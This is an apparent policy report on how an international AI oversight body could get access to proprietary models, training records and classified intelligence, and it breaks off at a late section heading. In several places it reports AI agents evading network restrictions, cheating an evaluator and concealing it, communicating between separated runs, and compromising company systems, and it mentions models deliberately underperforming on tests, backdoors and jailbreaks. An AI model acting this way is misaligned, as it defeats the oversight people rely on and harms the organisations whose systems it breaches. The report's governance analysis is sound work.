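# Giving an International AI Body Access to Proprietary Models and Classified Information

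## What would an international AI body need to see, and who holds it?

International agencies already inspect nuclear material and chemical plants. Since 2023, researchers, company employees and political leaders have proposed a similar body for artificial intelligence (AI), which would monitor the training of the most powerful systems and tell governments whether it is safe to continue. No such body exists as of December 2026. One practical difficulty is that AI companies and governments keep secret most of the evidence the body would have to judge.

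Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an international agreement at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, while keeping current safe applications available. Suppose a similar agreement is in force, and a company plans to train a larger model and argues that it can control the result. The states ask a panel of experts whether the training run may go ahead. Verification is a key part of the draft because the parties do not trust one another, so the panel could hardly take the word of the company or its government.

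There has been a little political progress towards this. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to open government talks on AI. In July, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists access and verification among the concerns that leave the US-China talks vulnerable.

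### Models and the people who make them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is a very large collection of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. To produce them, a developer runs huge quantities of text, images and code (the training data) through a network and adjusts the weights bit by bit until the model predicts the data well. The developer then trains the model further, rewarding it for success on tasks and teaching it to refuse harmful requests. Afterwards, staff and sometimes outsiders test it with standard exams and try to get dangerous help from it, such as help with a cyberattack.

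The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, reported in July that private firms produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025. American institutions made 59 of these models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. A small number of companies in the United States and China therefore make most of the decisions about data, safeguards and release, and hold the records of those decisions.

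### Four kinds of evidence

An international AI body would need to examine the model itself. Before release, only the developer has it. Afterwards, anyone with an account can use it, but the public version is a poor guide to its capabilities because filters and refusals hide what the model could do without them, and query limits stop testers from running enough trials for reliable statistics. An evaluator with deeper access can find out what someone could do with the model after stealing it or getting past its safeguards. Deeper access also gives the evaluator a better chance of catching a model that underperforms on purpose. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI considers this possible now that models can sometimes recognise a test.

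A leak of the weights is about the worst outcome an inspection could have, because the thief can train the safeguards away and the developer can't monitor or cut off the thief's use of the model. Leaks can also be partial. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that an evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word may be able to work out its size and parts of its design. These risks don't apply when developers publish their weights. An international body could examine those models without permission, though it would usually still lack the training data and the developer's own files.

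When the question is whether a training run may start or resume, there will be no finished model to test, so the experts have to reason from earlier models, checkpoints (versions saved partway through training) and the developer's plans. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that a company might submit a structured argument that a planned run is acceptably safe, much as the operators of nuclear power plants do. Such an argument relies heavily on the company's records, more so than a decision about releasing a finished product would.

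Training records include the training data, the methods for choosing and cleaning it, and how much computing power the developer used. The developer keeps them, and a cloud company that rented out the chips has some of them too. They can help determine whether a model could have learned, say, how to handle a particular pathogen from material that a filter missed. They can also show whether a training run stayed within an agreed size. If they leaked, competitors could replicate a company's data curation, and attackers could study its safety training for gaps. Even the location and capacity of a data centre can reveal strategic information. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, discusses this problem as the "transparency-security tradeoff".

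Internal safety evidence is what a developer has found out about its models' behaviour but not published, such as test results, incident reports and logs. Events at OpenAI in 2026 illustrate what it can contain. Between May and July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) got around network restrictions during the company's cybersecurity training and tests. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reports that they also communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep apart, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps. These events affected a second company, and both companies disclosed what had happened. If a similar episode were confined to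 one developer's machines, the only traces might be in its logs, and an international body without access to them might never learn of it.

The body could also use the same files to check a company's published claims. If a company reports only tests run with its safeguards on, its model looks less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. Charnock and colleagues think full transcripts of internal tests could expose this, but they understand why a company would hesitate to share them. A transcript may contain hazardous detail about specific pathogens or a working method for defeating a safeguard.

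Company files won't show the body whether someone else is training a model in secret. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that developers could rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction to escape controls, and that smugglers could move chips. Intelligence agencies look for such activity using satellites, intercepted communications and human sources. Their assessments matter to a halt because states that believe a rival is cheating may refuse to extend it, however dangerous experts judge the next model to be. If an assessment leaks, the target can learn how the agency got its information, and the agency may lose that source.

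### Degrees of access

Charnock and colleagues classify the ways a company can open a model to outsiders along three dimensions: access to the model, information about it, and time. For example, a company can let outsiders query a model for three days, or let them study its internals for two months with its training records available.

With black-box access, an evaluator can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, sometimes including the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. This is more useful if the developer supplies a version without safety training or switches off the filters. But evaluators can test only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so the results depend a good deal on how skilfully they choose them. White-box access lets the evaluator examine or modify the model's weights and inner workings. The evaluator can read the values that pass through the network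 as it handles an input, look for internal signs of deception, and retrain the model to see which abilities surface. Grey-box access lies between the two. The evaluator might see the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, or train the model further on a custom set of examples.

An evaluator can have white-box access without receiving a copy of the model, either by working through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers or by working at the developer's premises.

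The information an evaluator receives can range from a bare assurance to full internal files. OpenAI once gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. With full access, an evaluator would read the internal reports and transcripts. Evaluation time also varies. In 2025, Anthropic gave two outside evaluators, one of them Britain's AI Security Institute, less than a week with its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, signatories should allow at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

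Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions into access levels, each of which includes everything in the level above it in this table:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, a version without safety training, and the model's written reasoning | Topics in and out of the training data; claims about internal tests; safeguards and their performance | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, low-risk models |
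| AL2 | Grey-box: word probabilities, further training on the evaluator's data, responses of safety filters | Tool and run-time settings; detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: internal values, unrestricted retraining, full access to safety filters | Breakdown of the datasets; full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or decisions that depend on the result |

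A ruling on whether training may continue seems clearly to call for AL3. But when the scheme appeared in January 2026, its designers knew of no outside evaluator who had piloted white-box access on a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private. The evidence for the value of white-box access came from models with public weights, so an international body would be asking for an arrangement with almost no track record.

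To some extent, the body could accept less access, information or time in return for more of the others. Evaluators who can see word probabilities need fewer trials for a statistically sound result, which partly makes up for a short deadline. But a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on a particular trigger, is very hard to find with black-box access, even for someone who has the whole dataset. And a large set of documents is of little use to a team that has a week to read them.

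Charnock and colleagues believe that companies could offer AL2 today without significant security risk. They argue this mostly by analogy with safeguards in other industries, such as temporary accounts, escorts and confidentiality agreements. An AI company might reply that bank auditors don't work near anything as easy to copy or as dangerous as model weights. Oddly, evaluators at AL1, the lowest level, supposedly lack the time to design their own tests, yet they get at least 20 business days, roughly four times what the testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got. More important for a body that oversees a halt, the levels cover evaluations of particular models at cooperating companies, not intelligence about hidden training.

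### What exists in late 2026

The UN panel whose figures appear above is the closest thing to a world scientific authority on AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created it that August to synthesise and analyse existing research and to publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, with shorter briefs as needed. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The resolution gives them no right to demand documents or tests, and no procedure for receiving confidential material. It also confines the panel to the non-military domain, which would rule out much of what an intelligence agency might want to tell it. The Assembly allowed at most two members of any one nationality, and the 40 experts include two from the United States, two from China, one from Russia and one from Iran. This breadth helps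 the panel's standing as a world body, but it makes it hard to imagine the same people reading an American company's training records.

The panel does have freedom to publish. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a September press release, its findings need no UN approval and the secretariat does not direct its scientific work. That month it issued its brief on the OpenAI incident. The members relied on disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by METR and wider research. They could explain how such an incident happens, and they warned that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. They did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. They had no way to request better access, though it might not have made an estimate possible.

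Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) make a different criticism of the panel in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the brief treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical puzzle, and they list "structural opacity" among the panel's faults. A body that handled secret evidence would find the charge of opacity harder to answer than the current panel does.

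The International AI Safety Report is a separate project that grew out of the government summits on AI that began in Britain in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who also co-chairs the UN panel, leads it. The report reviews the science and carries no right to inspect anything. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), a summary of a discussion that February, reports that Bengio named the rapid rise of autonomous agents as a key emerging risk when asked what had changed since the 2025 edition.

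National AI institutes get closer to the evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown the British institute and its American counterpart details of their safeguards, including known weaknesses. On 4 August 2026, the British institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models in its controlled cyber tests (Dong, 2026, *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*). No ordinary user could have seen this. But the work depends on companies' agreement, and an institute has only as much time as it is given. In 2024, ten countries and the EU, but not China, agreed to link their institutes in a network. Belfield expected members to want to tell one another, for instance, when a company planned to begin training, and noted that they would need secure systems to do so. Two years on, IFP still recommends that the institutes work together on the technical capacity for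 verification, which suggests that much of it remains to be built.

Regulators can demand information and access that the institutes can only request. EU law lets the EU AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, require companies that offer models in Europe to provide documents and access to those models. Its authority covers only the EU market, and it answers only to the EU. China also has rules under which oversight bodies audit AI developers, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes, but those bodies answer to the Chinese government.

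The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported in July that government experts mainly receive the testing data that developers choose to share, and that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. This is the situation in most of the world.

### What the proposals ask for

Proposals for an international AI agency tend to start with computing power because that postpones the question of access. Training a frontier model takes many chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity, and an inspector can count chips without learning how a model works. The UN Scientific Advisory Board outlines a system in which developers would notify their government or a designated international body before training a highly capable model, and companies that rent out computing power would check for the notice before supplying any. The Board thinks outsiders can verify several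 things now or soon, including the amount of computing power, its rough location and compliance with safety-testing procedures, but that no one can yet reliably verify a model's inner workings to another party. Such an agency could confirm that a training run was as large as its owner declared well before it could confirm that the model was safe.

For anything beyond this, the Board suggests human-led audits, which "require some access and trust", tamper-resistant records, chips that report on their own use, and protection for whistleblowers. It also mentions neutral data centres, which rival states would build and guard together, and computing hardware that runs an agreed test on a secret model and reveals only the result. Expert opinion on hardware good enough for use between states varies widely. At one end, experts think it would take about two years and tens of millions of dollars, and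 at the other, they think it is impossible. This range is too wide to give planners much more than a warning.

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The national institutes would first agree on common tests, remote monitoring would follow, and agency staff would enter data centres only later. To monitor remotely, an auditor might send a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work. Belfield is more tentative about access to the models themselves. Independent testing under national law would need controlled access "and perhaps the weights themselves", while pilot projects would work out how to keep the agency's inspectors from spreading secrets. To encourage participation,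 governments could withhold chips from anyone who refused. Belfield concedes that the scheme would be much less useful if better algorithms let developers build frontier models with far less computing power. An agency could then no longer rely on counting chips, and would need the developers' records and models sooner.

The most recent proposal covers the two countries that matter most. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) start by observing that a goal such as safe development has to become a concrete claim before anyone can check it. They then discuss verification through oversight, proof and infrastructure as complementary approaches. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity and do not present any as ready. They think identifying arrangements that both countries could accept will take further research, testing and engagement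 with public authorities and industry.

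## Why do AI companies and governments refuse to share this evidence?

An international body would be asking companies to share some of their most valuable assets, and officials to tell foreigners things that domestic law may forbid them to reveal. Both have understandable reasons to hesitate, but a reason that justifies withholding one kind of evidence may not justify withholding another. Fear of theft, for example, is a strong reason not to hand over a model but a weak reason to withhold its test results.

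### Theft of the weights

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, made the case for guarding weights after interviewing 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies. All the expensive inputs to a model end up in its weights. RAND cited estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which a thief would not have to pay. The thief would still need chips to run the model, but RAND put the cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief would also need the model's architecture (the layout of the network), but may be able to infer it from the weights.

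A single stolen copy of a model's weights is a total loss because nobody can take it back. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites the leak as an example of accidental exposure. The leak is an awkward precedent for an international body because it followed a decision to share a model with vetted outsiders. A newsletter, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, describes a milder case from April 2026, in which an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview. This is a smaller loss than copied weights because the company can shut off the access.

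Neither case looks much like a well-run inspection. Meta let the files leave its control, whereas inspectors can work on a company's own machines. According to RAND, most work on a model doesn't require unrestricted access to the weights, so a company can provide an interface that resists copying. Frontier models also take up terabytes, which makes a bulk transfer easier to notice. Fear of theft is therefore a good reason not to send the weights to an international body, but a much weaker reason to bar its staff from company premises.

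RAND defined five security levels for protecting model weights, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker, from opportunistic criminals up to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack. Anthropic's policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), aimed to protect against most attackers, and the company expected to need a higher standard against theft by states. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly RAND's level 3, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. If that's right, a capable state may be able to steal a model without an inspector's help. But a company that struggles to keep intruders out also has some reason not to give inspectors access.

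The most ambitious plan for closing the gap is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from March that describes how companies could reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. The plan is meant to stop an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. Companies would keep the weights in enclaves on a network with no outside connection, and a physical cap would limit how much data could leave each enclave. Anyone studying the model's internals would work inside an enclave and run only software that the company had tested and signed.

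These security measures would both help and hinder an international inspector. The cap would prevent even a corrupt inspector from stealing the model weights. But the company under inspection would approve the inspector's tools, and only people with the highest level of vetting could enter the protected rooms unescorted. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting is enough or the government must be involved. If the US government vets the staff, foreign inspectors would probably need its approval too.

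### Methods and data

A company's methods are harder to secure than its model weights because they are scattered through code, documents and people's heads rather than kept in one known place. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), examines the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power that language models needed for a given performance halved about every eight months because of such insights. At that rate, a developer can match a two-year-old result with an eighth of the computing power.

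The study lists 44 routes by which insights can leak. The experts it consulted rated human routes, such as a careless conversation, as highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability. An inspector who reads training records could pick up a valuable insight without stealing anything, and could not unlearn it afterwards. A copy-proof terminal would not prevent this. At the strictest levels of protection, employers might have to restrict their researchers' travel and communications. International experts, who would go home to jobs in universities and ministries, would probably not accept such rules.

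Companies do have real secrets to protect, though they could easily exaggerate how much must stay secret. To judge whether a model might have learned to handle a pathogen, the body needs to know about one part of the training data, but not the company's methods for training cheaply. Limits on computing power are a harder case, because an agency that caps the size of training runs has to know how capable a model a given amount of computing power can produce, and that information is very close to the secret methods themselves.

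### Hazardous results and unwelcome ones

Companies can also point to the hazardous detail in their test transcripts, which may include working cyberattacks. Governments keep similar material secret. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that a US order of 2 June 2026 on early government access to new models relies on a classified benchmark of cyber ability. A company could therefore be unable to tell an international body what its own model was tested on.

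The danger of disclosure is real, but it justifies restricting who reads the details and how, much more than keeping the result from the body. Most panel members could manage with knowing what the testers attempted, how hard they tried and how often the model succeeded, while a few specialists read the rest in a secure room. The panel should not let a company alone decide which passages are too dangerous to show, because the company could use the same reason to hide embarrassing results.

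Companies also have reason to worry that an assessor's finding could lead a regulator to act, be cited by a plaintiff in court, or drive customers away. Hurel and colleagues recommend contract clauses that include liability waivers and "safe harbour" terms, but those cover good-faith research and do not protect the company from the consequences of a true and damaging finding. It is hard to measure how much this fear drives refusals, since companies have a strong incentive to cite security instead.

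### How the risk varies with the kind of access

Hurel and colleagues wrote their study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with input from 39 experts, some at frontier AI companies. They rate how much each kind of access would help someone cause each kind of harm. "High" means the attack would be significantly harder without that access, "medium" means the access helps but isn't the main route, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. The table gives their ratings for five of the harms, and a dash means they saw no applicable risk.

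| What the evaluator gets | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| System settings | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium |
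| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Connected tools and software | – | – | – | Medium | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |

The row for test data and results matters most to an international body. It lists no risk of model theft from sharing internal safety evidence, so protecting a model's weights is not a good reason for a company to withhold test reports. The main concern is that someone will leak the reports, a risk organisations have long managed with other sensitive documents. Even ordinary question-and-answer access carries some risk of theft, because a rival can train a copycat model on enough of the answers. In 2025, OpenAI alleged that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this.

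These judgements are based on workshops and published incidents, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Google supported the project, which could have biased the ratings towards caution, but the ratings for test results don't help a company that wants to keep those results secret. A more serious limit is that the study covered private evaluators but not government inspectors. I would expect several ratings to be higher for an inspector nominated by a rival state.

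### State secrets

Secrecy law binds officials and company staff even when they want to help. In the United States, Title 18 of the federal code makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to pass classified information about codes or communications intelligence to an unauthorised person. The National Security Act requires the Director of National Intelligence to protect sources and methods. The Atomic Energy Act restricts all data on the design of atomic weapons unless officials have declassified it, so a transcript in which a model gives accurate help with a warhead could itself be a legal secret. The Trade Secrets Act punishes federal employees who disclose a company's confidential information without legal authority. Under these laws, an American institute that had tested a model could not simply forward its file to an international panel.

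Chinese law restricts more of what ordinary businesses can share. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, lists science and technology among the fields that can contain state secrets. It also requires agencies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if leaked. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, organisations in China need official approval before they give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies. The Counter-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023, covers the illegal supply of documents and data that bear on "national security and interests", even when they are not state secrets. An engineer in Beijing who answered an inspector's question without explicit permission would take a personal risk.

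Both countries' laws allow the state to authorise sharing. A government that signed an agreement could also pass the necessary exemptions, so current law explains why officials refuse to share now but does little to justify the state's refusal.

Protecting intelligence sources is a stronger reason for refusing, since no exemption can restore a source that a leak has exposed. This reason applies mostly to raw intelligence, and an agency can often share its conclusions. But a panel that sees only the conclusions has little basis for judging them.

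Military use raises a different problem, because if an army relies on the same model as the public, a safety test also shows what the army's system can do and where it breaks. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, note that states want to limit military competition in a technology without giving up its civilian value. A government could exempt military versions from inspection, but a rival would then doubt the value of a halt in training. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from Oxford, assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for very sensitive work. They think states could verify rules on computing in data centres after about five years of serious effort, but that detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain very hard to check.

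### When a check reveals too much

Governments also fear that inspectors will spy. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, turn this fear into a theory of why rivals so seldom limit their weapons. One state might arm in secret, and another wants to monitor it. Monitoring has to be good enough to make cheating a bad bet, and Coe and Vaynman express the condition like this:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

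Here τ is the chance that monitoring exposes a secret effort in a given period, and λ is the chance that the effort succeeds in that period. S is what the two states together gain from the deal, W is what the cheater gets once armed, V is what it gets if the other side punishes it, k is the cost of the effort, and δ is the weight states give to the next period. The left side is the benefit the cheater stands to lose, and the right side is its expected gain.

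Suppose that k is negligible and that successful cheating is worth five times the joint benefit of the deal. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success per period, monitors must catch it at least 44% of the time. At a 15% chance of success, they must catch it 71% of the time. Faster-moving technologies therefore need more intrusive monitoring, which is a problem for AI because it is advancing quickly. Coe and Vaynman also assume that a state reveals a new weapon once it has one. A state might prefer to use a powerful model secretly, in which case monitoring would have to be even better.

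There is also an upper limit on how much monitoring a state can safely allow, because inspectors see more than what they came to check. If they learn enough about the other side's weaknesses, their own government may do better by attacking or building up its forces than by keeping the deal. An agreement is possible only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating stays within this limit. Coe and Vaynman call this tension the transparency-security trade-off, and they show that a deal is always available where monitoring gives away nothing extra.

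In Iraq in the 1990s, inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington would also have helped it remove the regime. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

Between the world wars, the naval powers could limit large warships without inspections, because spies could see ships under construction. They failed to limit aircraft. Civilian factories could switch to making bombers, so a limit would have required inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had run down.

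A narrower check saved the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Americans first asked for inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. They instead proposed monitoring a single production site with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing anything about the design of other missiles. The Soviets could still have hidden some violations, but both governments accepted the remaining uncertainty.

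AI is more like the aircraft than the battleships. Satellites can find a large data centre, but Harack and colleagues doubt that intelligence alone could reliably keep a state informed of what a rival is running inside one. They say the trade-off depends on how sensitive the exposed information is, how narrowly the check is limited to the question it must answer, and how much the other side's spies already know. A check that reveals only what a rival already knows does no further harm. Commercial secrets also matter. Harack and colleagues say the exposure of civilian biotechnology firms is one of the main reasons the treaty banning biological weapons has no formal verification system.

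They propose a neutral data centre as the equivalent of the missile sensor, like the one the UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions. One side could run its secret tests there on the other's secret model and learn only the results. They also advise states to keep AI data centres away from military equipment, so that an inspector who comes to count chips doesn't see anything else of interest.

Missile inspectors can check whether a missile is of a banned type, but AI inspectors would have no agreed test for whether a model is "safe to continue training". Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that many important properties of AI systems may remain impossible to verify even if states solve the security problems. They also doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against well-resourced states. They suggest that physical access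 can often substitute for missing technology, but more access would renew fears of spying.

### Which objections could safeguards or promises meet?

Technical safeguards best address the fear that someone will take the weights. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers be responsible for protected computing environments from which nothing can be exported. The same tools can keep hazardous transcripts in one room. But safeguards against leading states are still partly planned, with the highest security level targeted for 2028 or 2029.

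Protecting trade secrets depends more on promises, because people can leak what they remember. Hurel and colleagues list non-compete clauses, duties to destroy data and need-to-know access. Such terms work fairly well between a company and an evaluator in the same legal system. They would be harder to enforce against international officials, who usually have immunity for their official acts, or against a government that had secretly benefited from the breach. Companies' fear of lawsuits also calls for a legal answer, perhaps a rule that regulators and plaintiffs may not use evidence that a company gives the body. But people harmed by the company might then lose their best evidence. A state's consent is enough to satisfy its own secrecy law, but a promise of confidentiality won't satisfy an agency that expects a rival to recruit the inspectors.

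The remaining reason is that companies and governments don't want to be judged, which they rarely admit. In the 1980s, the Soviet political leadership dropped its objections to inspections only after concluding that its military was resisting them mainly to hide waste and incompetence. However, embarrassing information can also be a security risk. Exposing Britain's empty stores would have been humiliating, but it would also have given France reason to doubt Britain's promise of protection. Similarly, critics could use evidence that a company's safeguards fail, but so could attackers until the company fixes them.

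Offering a narrower check can help separate a company's motives for refusing. A company that fears theft should be able to accept inspectors on its own machines, and one that wants to keep its methods secret should be able to accept a vetted reader who reports only on safety. If it turns down every version, security no longer explains much of the refusal. But a company may also not be free to agree. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* treats the US export directive of June 2026 as direct evidence of the control Washington can exert over any AI lab, including over whom the lab lets in.

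## What happened when the European Union asked to test American models in 2026?

In 2026 the European Union tried to do much of what an international body would have to do. It acts for 27 countries, has no frontier AI company of its own, and wanted to test a closed model owned by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic agreed around the start of June, and the EU gained the legal power to require access in August, but it did not confirm that its testers had the model until 10 September.

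### The spring negotiations

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and described it as better than most human experts at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company did not release it but let selected technology partners and security firms use it through a programme called Project Glasswing. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested it directly. By May, EU authorities had seen very little of it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had met Anthropic four or five times without getting access. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested the model, its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, avoided the question.

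OpenAI volunteered access to a model with similar hacking skills. LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, reports that George Osborne, a former British chancellor who led the talks for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission with the offer in May. The offer also made a competitor look bad, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond to an unwelcome request. The Commission had not decided whether ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency), the EU AI Office or one of its own departments would get the model, and Regnier gave no specifics about how they would protect it.

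LaCasse also describes a hearing in the European Parliament on 6 May, which Anthropic declined to attend, citing short notice. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told members that her staff's analysis had found significant capabilities in Mythos. She also confirmed that the office had no access to the model, so the analysis presumably relied on what others had published.

In the spring, the White House had already told Anthropic that it opposed adding about 70 companies to the roughly 50 that could use Mythos, citing computing capacity and security, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. It had not yet issued any formal order.

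At the end of May, Commission officials travelled to San Francisco to ask for access to the model, as Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) had said they would. Anthropic agreed within days, and on 1 June Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing.

The EU then had nowhere suitable to use the model. It first had to set up a mechanism with proper security safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. A source in Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* said the priority was to agree terms that guaranteed "secure access" on the European side. An international body could avoid this delay by building its secure facility before making its first request.

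### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, was available only to approved users. On 12 June, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it had to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic switched the models off for all customers to be sure of complying.

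The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that an Amazon researcher had found one in Fable 5 and that Amazon's chief executive told officials. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence, that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws. Outsiders could not check who was right because the government had withheld its evidence from the public and, if Anthropic's account is accurate, had shared little of it with the company.

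Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has often sent such letters to companies selling chips to China, but that this one was unprecedentedly broad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One covers military-intelligence uses by customers from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. Lutnick applied it to all foreigners and did not identify any such use. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

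The directive applied to Anthropic's own staff because US law recognises "deemed exports". The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, sets out the rule in *§ 734.13 Export*. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. If a Canadian engineer on a work visa reads controlled source code in San Francisco, the law treats the code as exported to Canada. American citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign.

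Lawyers disagree about whether using a model over the internet counts as a "release." The Harvard Law Review essay argues that calling it one is a considerable stretch. The user receives answers but never sees the weights, architecture or source code, and under a 2016 Commerce rule, merely potential access to technology is not a release. Commerce could argue that rivals might copy a model through its answers, but the rules also exempt compiled software from deemed exports, even though an engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), written before the letter became public, calls the government's legal authority plausible but the facts murky.

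Congress also had trouble getting answers. Four members asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the decision and the criteria for reversing it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July the head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026).

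On 26 June Commerce dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate with it on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the two sides settled the matter in private letters and published no standard for imposing or lifting the controls.

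### Would an international body have been shut out?

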